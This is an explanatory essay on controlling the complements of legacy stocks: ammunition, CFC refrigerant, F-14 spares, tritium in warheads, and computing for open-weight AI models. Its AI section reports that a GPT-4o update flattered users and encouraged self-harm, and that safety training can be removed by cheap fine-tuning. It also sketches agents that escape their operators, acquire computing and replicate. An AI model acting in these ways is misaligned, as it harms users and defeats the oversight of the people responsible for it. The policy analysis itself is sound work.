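# Controlling the consumables and complements of a legacy stock, from ammunition to AI computing

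## What a legacy stock is and why states control what it needs

A legacy stock is the units of a product already in circulation when a government begins to control that product. Most bans apply to manufacture, import or sale, so they stop the stock from growing but leave existing units in working order. A rifle bought the week before a ban still works after the ban takes effect. If the product is durable, the harm that led to the ban can continue for decades.

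A government can buy or seize the stock itself. In 1996 and 1997, Australia bought back about 650,000 firearms and paid for them with a temporary tax. Americans privately own roughly six hundred times that many guns, so compulsory collection there would be very expensive. It would also be largely unlawful, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Constitution protects an individual right to keep a handgun at home. A government cannot collect a stock owned by a foreign state without going to war.

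For these reasons legislators often choose grandfathering, which means letting existing owners keep or use what new buyers may no longer obtain. The US federal assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, let owners keep and resell the rifles and magazines they already had. Grandfathering makes a law easier to pass, but it leaves the legacy stock in place.

Governments may be able to control these units indirectly. Many products are useless without another product, which economists call a complement. A gun needs cartridges, an aircraft needs tyres and seals, and a computer program needs a computer. A government that cannot collect the guns may still be able to restrict the cartridges, because owners have to keep buying them.

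How often owners need to buy more depends on the complement. Ammunition is a consumable, a complement that is used up. An owner who fires 200 rounds a year and has 1,000 stored can keep shooting for five years after sales stop. Refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator or air conditioner, circulates in a closed loop. Owners need more only after a leak or a repair, so a tight system can outlast a shortage that disables a leaky one. The need for aircraft parts is similarly uneven, because parts wear out at different rates, and a single missing part can ground the aircraft.

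Running a program on a computer, by contrast, uses electricity and time but leaves the machine ready for the next job. A government that stops the sale of new computers therefore takes nothing away from people who already have one, at least until the hardware fails. Electricity is a consumable, but suppliers cannot easily withhold it from one kind of computing while serving everything else.

### Three historical cases

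The ammunition case concerns the largest stock, the firearms held by American civilians, which the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated at about 393 million in 2017. A well-maintained gun lasts for generations, but each cartridge fires only once. Some governments have tried to screen the people who buy cartridges.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, made chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants scarce. Under the treaty, industrialised countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, but owners could keep running equipment that depended on CFCs. In the United States alone, this equipment included roughly 100 million air-conditioned cars and 80,000 large chillers in buildings.

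The aircraft case is much smaller and has a single owner. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution, then cut off the supply of parts. Iran kept the aircraft and had to find another way to keep them flying.

Complement controls worked to a different degree in each case, and the next section sets out seven conditions that help explain why. The same conditions can then be applied to a newer kind of stock, whose units are files.

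### Model weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good enough. During inference, which follows training, a computer runs a question or other input through the weights to produce output. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing. Inference takes much less, though the largest models still need more than an ordinary laptop. A later section covers how much computing a copy needs.

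Many developers keep their weights private, and customers send requests over the internet to machines the developer controls. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one of each kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot undo its release of gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

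A developer's control over a model after release depends on where inference takes place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can still do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Each of these depends on requests passing through the developer's machines. A person who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer no requests, so the developer cannot monitor their usage or cut them off. The developer can publish a safer version, but the holder does not have to install it.

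Holders can also alter the models they have. Developers often ship an open-weight model with filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but anyone who has the weights can leave the filters off. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to avoid, but a holder can remove them by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A holder can then upload the altered version for others to download and alter again, so a regulator who tests the original for safety learns little about the versions in use.

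*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, supports open weights but acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is good evidence because it goes against the signatories' interest. They still object to withholding weights. Attackers already use advanced AI, they argue, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never see. Toh and Jain recognise many benefits of openness but conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable systems. This dispute is about future releases, and its outcome will not remove the copies people already have.

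Released weights cannot be recalled, but Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop offering it as a service. Many users never download weights; they pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells access. Pressure on hosts and download sites can therefore reduce use, and governments have some experience of restricting a hosted model. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to its model Fable 5. Such an order works only through a company that controls access, so it does not reach a person who has a copy of the model and a suitable computer.

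Model weights are a harder problem than guns or chillers because they are easy to copy and do not wear out. A ban on gun sales caps the lawful stock, but anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand more with almost no effort. Guns rust and compressors fail, so a physical stock slowly shrinks by itself. People do abandon old models when better ones appear, which has some of the same effect, but a criminal who is satisfied with an old model can keep it indefinitely. No one knows how large the stock of weights is, either. Download counts include repeat downloads and miss copies shared privately, and Casper and colleagues describe the spread and use of open models as difficult to track.

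### Four kinds of holder

The effect of a shortage depends on who holds the stock. The first group of holders is ordinary users, such as businesses, universities, hobbyists and public bodies. Shivam describes Indian companies that have built products on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. These users buy computing openly and obey licensing rules, so any restriction on complements will reach them first, even though governments have the least reason to stop them.

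Criminals have copies of the same files. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and other researchers have found variants of open models tuned for malicious tasks. A criminal may need only a small amount of computing, and can buy it under a false name, steal it, or use a machine bought for video games. To the seller, such a customer looks much like a member of the first group, a difficulty that sellers of ammunition also face.

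States are the third kind of holder. They can build large reserves before a control begins, run their own data centres, buy through front companies and pay for domestic substitutes, and no foreign regulator can inspect them without their consent. But a state that wants to use a model across its army or intelligence services needs so much computing that it is hard to hide. Iran was in a similar position with its F-14s. It had money, engineers and time, but its opponent knew exactly which aircraft it owned.

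The fourth kind is a copy running with no responsible owner. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. An agent might keep running after its operator has abandoned it or lost control of it, and a sufficiently capable one might obtain computing for itself. Toh and Jain place at the top of their scale of autonomy a system that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment, and they list autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities that evaluators should test for. This is still more a scenario to plan for than a known population of holders. It matters here because courts would have no responsible owner to fine or imprison. The copy must still run on somebody's machine, though, and a government can deal with the person or company that owns the machine. None of the historical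 cases has an equivalent, since guns cannot obtain their own ammunition.

### China's draft export controls of October 2026

A recent Chinese proposal shows what a control on new supply means for a legacy stock of models. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require an export licence for the other 26.

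Weights are among the technologies that would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the restriction would cover a model's weights, source code and architecture if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the individual numbers in its weights), or if it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, checked the first two thresholds against existing models, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the closest was at about a fifth of it. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0. The top-ten test is the vaguest because ranking bodies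 disagree and the draft doesn't specify any of them.

The ministries exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. If one of the four large models has public weights, the control does not cover them, whatever their size. Shivam concludes that the proposal does not by itself require anyone to stop using a Chinese model they have already downloaded. This is grandfathering, and the drafters had little choice, because a licensing rule applies when a technology crosses the border and these files have already crossed it.

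China's commerce ministry says future open releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic export licences, cleared more or less on filing, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an account for the state news agency Xinhua. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, because the weights would stay in China. Installing the model on machines abroad would count as an export, with automatic licences available where the risk is lower, for instance on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thought it unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice and warned that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

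ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final, since any model public by then is exempt. Gun sales can rise before a ban for a similar reason. Announcing a control on new supply can therefore enlarge the stock that the control will not cover.

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the revised catalogue appears not to have been final by early December. Shortly after the consultation closed, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, still referred to the additions as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, does too, although the law firm may have written it before the consultation ended. One part is already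 binding. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register with the commerce ministry beforehand, and the duty also covers exports that were already under way that day. It does not cover a model that a foreign user had already downloaded, because that export was complete.

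## When a shortage disables a stock

Restricting a complement can leave owners with none to use, or make it so expensive that they choose to stop using the stock. The effect of a physical shortage is easier to calculate because it depends on only four quantities.

### How long a reserve lasts

Let N be the number of units in use and c the amount of the complement that each unit needs in a year, so that the whole stock needs cN. Some supply usually continues after a control begins. The law may allow it, owners may recover it from retired units, and smugglers may bring it in. Call the yearly total of this resupply q, and call the amount already in storage R. If the stock needs more than the resupply, owners draw the difference from storage every year, and the reserve lasts

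R / (cN − q) years.

After that, owners have only the resupply, which can keep q/c units running. If q is at least cN, the reserve never runs out and the control disables no units.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 cooling machines each lose 2 kg of refrigerant a year, or 2,000 kg in total. Their owners recover 1,000 kg a year and draw the other 1,000 kg from a stored reserve of 6,000 kg, which lasts six years. From the seventh year on, the recovered refrigerant is enough for 500 machines.

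When need and resupply are close, a small change in either can greatly change how long the reserve lasts. If smugglers bring in 500 kg a year, owners draw half as much from storage each year, and the reserve lasts twelve years instead of six. Fixing enough leaks to cut each machine's need from 2 kg to 1.5 kg has the same effect. A regulator who slightly underestimates smuggling or owners' savings can therefore predict the shortage years too early.

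So far the number of machines has stayed at 1,000. Now suppose that 8% of the remaining machines retire each year, while recovery stays at 1,000 kg.

| Year | Machines in use | Need (kg) | Drawn from reserve (kg) | Reserve at year's end (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 846 | 1,693 | 693 | 3,467 |
| 5 | 716 | 1,433 | 433 | 2,477 |
| 7 | 606 | 1,213 | 213 | 1,946 |
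| 9 | 513 | 1,026 | 26 | 1,804 |

In the tenth year the machines need only 944 kg of refrigerant, less than owners recover. By then the machines have used about 4,200 kg from storage, and they never need the other 1,800 kg, so there is no shortage. With a starting reserve of 3,000 kg, there would be a temporary shortage. Storage would be empty by the end of the fourth year, and in the fifth year there would be enough refrigerant for only 500 of the 716 surviving machines. By the tenth year only 472 machines would be left, and all of them could run again.

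This result depends on recovery staying constant. If recovery shrank by 8% a year along with the stock, it would always cover half the need. The original 6,000 kg would then run out towards the end of the eighth year, and half the remaining machines would stop. Forecasting a shortage therefore requires knowing where the recovered supply comes from as well as how large it is today.

### When a higher price reduces use

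A complement usually becomes expensive well before it runs out. Economists have studied how buyers respond to this since Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), in which Marshall considered how far plasterers could raise their wages by refusing to work for housebuilders. People want plastering because they want houses, so the demand for plasterers is a derived demand. Marshall reasoned that plasterers could win the largest rise if builders had no good substitute for them, if buyers would pay more for a house rather than go without, if plastering was a small part of the cost of a house, and if builders could make the other trades accept less.

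Like the plasterers, a regulator wants substitutes to be poor, but its other interests are the opposite of theirs. The plasterers gain if builders put up just as many houses at a higher price, whereas a regulator needs people to use the product less.

If the price of a complement rises by p percent and other prices stay the same, use of the product falls by about s × η × p percent, where s is the complement's share of the cost of using the product and η is the percentage by which use falls when that cost rises by 1%. With η at 0.5 and a price rise of 20%, use falls by about 6% if the complement makes up 60% of the cost, but by only about 0.5% if it makes up 5%.

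Sales of the complement can fall much further than use does. John Hicks gave the algebra in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In its simplest form, purchases of the complement fall by about [s × η + (1 − s) × σ] × p percent, where σ measures how easily users can replace the complement with something else. If σ is 0.8 in the example with a 5% share, purchases fall by nearly 16% while use still falls by 0.5%. A regulator who looked only at sales would think the control was working. Hicks also corrected Marshall by showing that a larger cost share makes purchases more sensitive to price only if η is greater than σ.

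Having already bought the product gives owners of a legacy stock another reason to keep paying. Suppose an old cooling machine costs $400 a year to run, excluding refrigerant, and a replacement would cost $600 a year in total, including its purchase price. An owner who needs 2 kg of refrigerant a year will pay up to $100 per kg before replacing the machine. If the price rose from $20 to $60 per kg, that owner would pay another $80 a year and keep the old machine.

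Higher prices also change the quantities in the reserve formula. They make it worthwhile to recover and smuggle more of the consumable and to fix more leaks, so a forecast based on behaviour before the control will usually predict a shortage sooner than it arrives. Some of these effects appeared in the United States with the refrigerant R-22, which a later section covers.

A price rise drives out the people who value the product least per unit of the complement they use, not specifically those who do harm. A criminal who needs very little of the complement can easily outbid a hobbyist who needs a lot.

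### Seven conditions

The arithmetic and the price rules suggest seven conditions under which controlling a complement is likely to work. In the table, a "yes" favours the control.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The product is useless without the complement | Does a unit stop doing its job when the complement is gone? |
| Use depletes the complement | Does the owner have less of it after each use? |
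| Reserves are small | At the present rate of use, would stored supplies run out within a few years? |
| Substitutes are poor | Would the best replacement cost far more or work far worse? |
| Suppliers are few and visible | Could inspectors find and check nearly every source, including recovery and smuggling? |
| Harmful use needs much more of the complement than harmless use | Would a ration that satisfies harmless users stop harmful ones? |
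| The stock loses value before workarounds mature | Will owners give up most units before they find another way to supply them? |

If a product works without the complement, or if a cheap substitute exists, controlling the complement achieves little, even if it has few suppliers. If use does not deplete the complement, a control can limit how many units run at once but cannot exhaust an existing supply. This is the main difficulty with controlling AI chips, which can do one job after another. A large reserve is a less serious problem because it only delays a shortage, although the delay gives owners time to find substitutes and new suppliers.

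Harmful use rarely needs more of the complement than harmless use. Someone who commits a crime with a gun may fire a few rounds, while a sport shooter can fire hundreds in an afternoon. A ration would end sport shooting before it was small enough to stop the criminal. When harmful use does need more, the regulator can leave small purchases alone and monitor large ones, which also makes the control cheaper and less unpopular.

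The loss of value over time is harder to judge, because attrition both helps and hinders a control. Owners have less reason to invest in workarounds when their stock is shrinking quickly. But attrition also leaves more of the complement for each surviving unit. In the table of cooling machines, it removed the shortage altogether. A government may then credit the control for a decline that would have happened anyway.

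### Tritium in nuclear warheads

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is the extreme case of a complement that runs down, because it decays even when nobody uses it. About 5.5% of it decays each year, which gives it a half-life of 12.3 years. In the 1980s some physicists and arms-control advocates proposed using this decay to shrink the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

Most modern warheads need tritium for a step called boosting. *Awash in Tritium*, a draft paper by Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991) for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), describes the process. Designers put a few grams of tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, inside a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. When the core begins to explode, the heat fuses the two gases. The fusion releases a burst of neutrons, which speeds up the chain reaction in the core. Boosting lets designers build a lighter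 warhead with the same explosive power.

A boosted warhead still explodes without tritium, but far less powerfully. In 2020 Robert Kelley, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gave the example of the British Trident warhead, whose yield would fall from about 100 kilotons, equivalent to 100,000 tons of TNT, to about 0.3 kilotons. Kelley calls the smaller yield militarily insignificant. But it equals about 300 tons of TNT, far more than any conventional bomb contains, so tritium only partly meets the condition that the product is useless without the complement.

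Tritium decays in the reserve as well as inside the warheads. If production stops, a country with total inventory I will have I × (1/2)^(t/12.3) left after t years. The shortage begins when this falls below the amount its warheads need. A spare supply equal to 25% of that need lasts about four years, and one equal to 100% lasts 12.3 years. From then on, the number of warheads the country can keep charged halves every 12.3 years. Hoarding is therefore a poor defence, since each doubling of the inventory delays the shortage by only another 12.3 years.

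The amounts are small. IEER, an American institute that studies energy and the environment, calculated that about 10,000 warheads with 4 grams of tritium each would need roughly 2.2 kg of new tritium a year to offset decay. Commercial uses, such as illuminated exit signs, took about 0.4 kg a year. Most tritium therefore went into weapons, and a limit could have left enough for civilian users but too little to maintain an arsenal.

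#### The 1988 proposal

The idea attracted attention because the United States had just lost its tritium supply. By the end of August 1988, all three operable reactors at Savannah River, a weapons plant in South Carolina, had shut down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*, one was undergoing maintenance and safety work, another had stopped because its cooling lake was too warm in summer, and the third had shut down after an unexplained power surge.

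That September, J. Carson Mark, Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal published "The Tritium Factor as a Forcing Function in Nuclear Arms Reduction Talks" in the journal *Science*. Mark had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American warheads. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop and a 1989 book named after the article. The workshop considered whether the two superpowers could agree to stop making tritium and then cut their arsenals at the rate tritium decays.

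Mark said that decay would give negotiators a "built-in deadline" (Smith, 1989, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*, Washington Post). Negotiators cannot postpone radioactive decay as they can a deadline they set themselves. The Nuclear Control Institute, Leventhal's organisation in Washington, estimated that the two countries would have to retire up to half of 25,000 warheads. The 25,000 figure presumably covers only long-range weapons, because the American stockpile alone held about 22,000 warheads of all types.

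#### Objections

Some of the proposal's opponents favoured arms control. Smith reports that the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists supported a ban on producing plutonium but opposed one on tritium because it might affect the two sides unequally. Tritium decays at the same rate everywhere, but one country may have a larger reserve or warheads that need less. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1989) objected that only the American reactors had stopped. If the shortage forced the United States to retire warheads while the Soviet Union kept its own, it argued, the result would be unilateral disarmament. A mutual ban would have met this objection but not the NRDC's concern about unequal effects.

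Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, warned that a country could design warheads that used little or no tritium, or make tritium secretly in civilian power reactors or ships' reactors. New designs would probably have been larger for the same yield and taken years to develop. Secret production was the greater danger because warheads need so little tritium. By IEER's figures, each warhead loses about 0.22 grams a year, so a hidden source of 100 grams a year could keep about 450 warheads supplied.

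Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff called the idea "a technical solution to a political problem". He said it would have forced cuts whether or not they benefited national security. Supporters could reply that an agreed halt is itself a political decision. His objection is stronger against the hope that decay would hold two governments to an agreement they no longer wanted, since either could restart production.

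Mark himself weakened the idea of a deadline when he argued against building new reactors. He told Congress in 1989 that tritium from retired warheads could largely meet American needs for several years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Halting Supply of Nuclear Materials*. Retired warheads supply the ones that remain, so an arsenal shrinking by 5.5% a year, the rate at which tritium decays, never runs short. If governments were already making slower cuts, decay would only speed them up.

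#### What happened

The superpowers never agreed to stop producing tritium, but the United States made no new tritium for about fifteen years. That period is a partial test of what an agreed cutoff would have done.

Predictions of a shortage soon proved wrong. The 1989 commentary in the Los Angeles Times predicted that the reserve would run out that summer. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC had explained to the same newspaper in 1988 why it could last longer. Technicians normally recharged warheads every four or five years, after 20% to 25% of the tritium had decayed, apparently without reducing the yield. If they replaced only half of what had decayed, each warhead should remain acceptable for at least another two years, and a nine-month reserve could last eighteen months or more. Officials also said that Britain, France or Canada could supply tritium in an emergency.

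By 1991 warhead retirements had changed the outlook for tritium much more than partial refills could. Cochran and colleagues modelled how long the American supply would last if production never restarted. Existing tritium would last until 2000 if the country kept about 12,000 warheads from 2000 onwards, until 2009 if it cut its stockpile to 6,200 by 2010, and until 2014 if it cut to 4,000. Cochran's group opposed restarting the reactors, but the Energy Department, which wanted to restart them, soon produced a similar estimate. According to a Los Angeles Times editorial (1992), the department estimated in 1992 that current supplies would last 16 years for 6,300 warheads, which would have meant a shortage in about 2008.

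Cochran and colleagues put the American stockpile at 23,400 warheads in 1987. The planned reduction to 12,000 by 2000 would have removed about half of them, and about half of any tritium decays in twelve years. The arsenal was therefore on course to shrink at almost the pace that the 1988 proposal would have required, but without a tritium treaty.

The size of the reserve was a policy choice. In 1990 the Energy Department began requiring five years' supply in storage, which Cochran and colleagues considered an attempt to justify new production. They calculated that, with 12,000 warheads, reducing the requirement to two years would postpone the need to restart a reactor from 1991 to 1997. When an owner announces a shortage, therefore, its reserve may only have fallen below a target that the owner set.

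In March 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cancelled the restart of the last Savannah River reactor, on which the department had spent about $1.5 billion since 1988. Physics Today's *As Arms Race Ends, DOE Pulls Plug on Tritium Production* (1993) attributes the lower need for tritium to arms-reduction treaties and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The department was recharging its remaining warheads with tritium from surplus ones, and probably needed no new supply until as late as 2012. According to a later post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the Soviet collapse overtook the negotiations that Mark had hoped to influence. The United States cut its arsenal for political reasons, which then relieved the shortage.

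The Energy Department used the time to develop another source. It began producing tritium in a commercial power reactor in 2003, according to the Lyncean Group's *US tritium production for the nuclear weapons stockpile* (2020). Loy's *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals* (2025) dates the change to 2004 and identifies the plant as Watts Bar. The new source had problems, and the Lyncean Group described the weapons complex in 2020 as struggling to supply enough tritium. But the department had found its workaround while thousands of warheads were still in service, so tritium did not meet the condition that a stock lose its value before workarounds mature.

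#### Later versions of the proposal

Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed including tritium in a wider ban on producing material for weapons and placing civilian plants under international controls. They examined every way a country could divert more than one gram of tritium within a year. That threshold is not too strict, since one gram a year would keep four or five warheads charged.

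Kelley's 2020 commentary proposes a separate treaty to end tritium production. He argues that inspectors could watch for unusual reactor activity and sample the air for escaped tritium, and that secret stockpiles would be pointless because they decay. Rahman (2026), in *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility*, supports the treaty but warns that research reactors and particle accelerators could make tritium secretly. Decay protects well against old stockpiles but not against a hidden plant that keeps producing tritium.

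Kelley also acknowledges that India and Pakistan may have warheads that use no tritium, in which case a ban would weaken other countries' arsenals without affecting those warheads. He sees the slow pace of the process as an advantage because it gives a dissatisfied government time to withdraw. That might persuade cautious governments to sign, but it would also let them restart production before the shortage disabled many warheads. Some would not need a dedicated military reactor. The United States already makes tritium at a civilian power station, and France announced in 2024 that it would do the same using two reactors at its Civaux power station.

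## Ammunition for guns already owned

Ammunition easily meets the first two of the seven conditions, since a gun cannot fire without cartridges and every shot uses one up. The other conditions are harder to meet because cartridges last for decades if kept dry, and most buyers want them for target practice, hunting or self-defence. American legislators have therefore concentrated on who may buy ammunition and have seldom tried to make it scarce for everyone.

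### Federal records and Moynihan's tax

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, a few months after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The Act required ammunition dealers to have a federal licence and record each buyer's name, age and address. It also stopped ordinary buyers from ordering ammunition by mail from another state.

The records, which dealers kept on paper in their shops, were of little use to police. Congress dropped the requirement for most rifle and shotgun ammunition in 1969 and for .22 rimfire cartridges, which are cheap and very common, in 1982. By 1986 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which enforced the Act, had concluded that ammunition records had no substantial value to law enforcement. That year's Firearm Owners' Protection Act abolished most of the remaining ammunition controls, including the dealer's licence and the mail-order ban,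 and required records only for armour-piercing rounds. However, the 1968 system was a poor test of sales records in general, because police rarely checked buyers' names against lists of convicted felons.

Federal law still prohibits felons from possessing ammunition, but it does not require a shop to find out whether a customer is one.

In the 1990s Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York, argued that the United States had enough handguns for two centuries but only enough ammunition for about four years, so Congress should control the ammunition. Some of his bills would have banned certain handgun calibres. In 1993 he proposed raising the federal tax on most handgun ammunition from 11% to 50%, with a tax of 10,000% on the Black Talon, a bullet designed to expand inside the body. Winchester, the manufacturer, withdrew the Black Talon from public sale within weeks. Congress passed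 none of the bills.

### California's checks

California has the most complete system of ammunition control in the United States. In 2016 its voters approved Proposition 63, under which gun owners would apply for a permit to buy ammunition. The permit would have cost $50 and lasted four years, according to the trial court decision in *Rhode v. Bonta* (S.D. Cal. 2024). The legislature replaced the permit with a check at every purchase, which began on 1 July 2019. New York started checking ammunition purchases in 2023. Illinois, New Jersey and a few other states instead require buyers to hold a licence or identity card, which is closer to what California's voters approved.

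A law can act at several points between the factory and the gun, and California uses nearly all of them.

| Point of control | California's rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Licensed vendors must handle every sale, including private ones | Police rarely see a private sale that skips the vendor |
| Buyer | Felons and some other groups may not have ammunition | A friend with a clean record can buy it for them |
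| Each purchase | The vendor needs the state's approval before handing over the goods | The check does not limit the quantity |
| Sales record | The vendor reports the buyer, the type of ammunition and the amount | Ordinary cartridges carry no serial number that leads back to a sale |
| Tax | The state has charged 11% since July 2024, in addition to the federal tax | Someone who needs few rounds pays little |
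| Mail order | The buyer must collect the order from a vendor in person | A friend can collect it |
| Ammunition from other states | Residents must have it delivered through a California vendor | The state does not routinely search cars at its borders |

*Rhode v. Bonta* (Ikuta, 2025), a later appeals court opinion, describes four ways to get approval to buy ammunition. Most buyers use the standard check, which costs $1. The vendor enters the buyer's details, and a state computer checks that they match an entry in California's firearm records and that the buyer is not on a list of gun owners who have lost the right to own a gun. The approval lasts 18 hours.

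A buyer with no matching firearm record can pay $19 for a basic check, which covers a single purchase. A computer searches four databases, covering criminal history, mental health prohibitions, restraining orders and wanted persons. If the buyer's name appears in any of them, an analyst reviews the entry. Basic checks take five or six days on average. The third route is a certificate of eligibility, which requires fingerprints and costs $22 a year, plus $1 at each purchase. Finally, a gun buyer can buy ammunition in the same transaction, usually after the state's ten-day wait for the gun.

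Most buyers therefore pay very little. Someone who buys once a month with the standard check pays $48 over four years, almost exactly the price of the permit that the legislature dropped. The cost falls mainly on people whose records do not match, such as buyers who have moved since registering a gun or who own only rifles bought before 2014, when California began keeping records of rifle and shotgun sales.

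Such mismatches are common. According to state figures filed in court, the system refused 101,047 of 616,257 standard checks in the first seven months, or 16%, but identified only 188 buyers as legally prohibited from having ammunition. The refusal rate later fell to about 11%, or roughly 58,000 refusals in half a year, according to Judge Roger Benitez's 2024 ruling on the law, a figure Fortune (2025) also reports. The Times of San Diego reports more than 1 million checks a year, so the system probably refuses over 100,000 purchases annually.

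The number of wrongful refusals is harder to estimate. Most refusals seem to result from missing or mismatched records, but a mismatch does not prove that the buyer was eligible. Some people try several times, and others pass later by correcting their records or paying for the basic check. According to Fox News, California officials counted 191 reports in 2024 of "armed and prohibited individuals" whom the checks had stopped. The phrase refers to people known to own a gun who have lost the right to have one, so the figure may leave out prohibited buyers with no gun on record. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the system would refuse about 50 purchases for each prohibited buyer it stopped.

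Those 191 reports may be more useful than refusing the sales. From each one, the police can learn that a person who should have surrendered a gun probably still has it, and sometimes where that person lives. California lists more than 20,000 such people and has too few agents to visit them all. An attempt to buy ammunition is a good reason to visit someone on the list first.

### Evidence from shops and underground markets

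The best evidence that prohibited people buy ammunition in ordinary shops comes from Los Angeles, which made dealers record their customers long before the state did. *The Criminal Purchase of Firearm Ammunition* (Tita, Braga and colleagues, 2006) used dealers' records from April and May 2004 to check the criminal histories of about 2,000 buyers. Of these buyers, 2.6% (margin of error 1.9% to 3.2%) had a felony conviction or another disqualification. This group bought 10,050 rounds in the two months, roughly 200 each.

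The study shows that some prohibited people will buy ammunition openly when nobody checks. It could not show whether any of the 10,050 rounds were used in a crime, or whether the buyers would have failed to get ammunition if a shop had refused to sell it to them.

California's first seven months of checks suggest that many prohibited buyers stay away once checks begin. The 188 people identified amount to 0.03% of standard checks, more than 80 times lower than the rate in Los Angeles. The comparison is rough, because Tita and colleagues counted people while the state counted purchases, and some of the buyers refused for a mismatch may also have been prohibited. But deterrence probably explains much of the difference, since people who know they will fail a check do not usually take one. Those deterred may have stopped buying ammunition or asked a friend to buy it, and the state's figures cannot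 distinguish between the two.

Sacramento used its records more actively. From 2008 the city required dealers to send buyers' details to the police electronically. The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports that by the end of 2010 the police had identified 156 prohibited buyers and seized 84 guns. The sales had already taken place, so the benefit came from the investigations that followed. A record may work better than a check for finding prohibited buyers, because those who don't expect to be refused are more likely to give their real names.

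*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) examines how people in Chicago get guns when they cannot buy from a shop. It draws on interviews with gang members, illegal gun dealers, thieves, police and teenagers, along with surveys of people under arrest and official records of crimes and seized guns. Buyers on the illegal market paid well above the shop price for guns, and many attempted deals fell through. Some interviewees also described trouble getting ammunition. The paper attributes these difficulties mainly to the market's small size and the risks of illegal dealing, which make it hard for buyers and sellers to find and trust one another.

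A check could matter for a teenager with a borrowed gun and no contacts, because the quarrel may be over after a delay of a few days. It matters much less to a gang in which one member has a clean record and can buy for the others. The interviews cover only a few neighbourhoods in one city and do not show how many shootings a lack of cartridges prevented.

#### Buying across the border

Local rules are easy to avoid because shops in the next town sell the same cartridges. A buyer in Sacramento who did not want the police to have a record could drive to a shop outside the city limits. In 2016, Cook County, which contains Chicago, introduced a per-cartridge tax of 5 cents on most ammunition and 1 cent on .22 rimfire. A person buying 1,000 rounds taxed at 5 cents could save $50 by driving to the next county. We can't easily tell how many purchases moved in either place, because dealers across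 the line did not have to report their sales.

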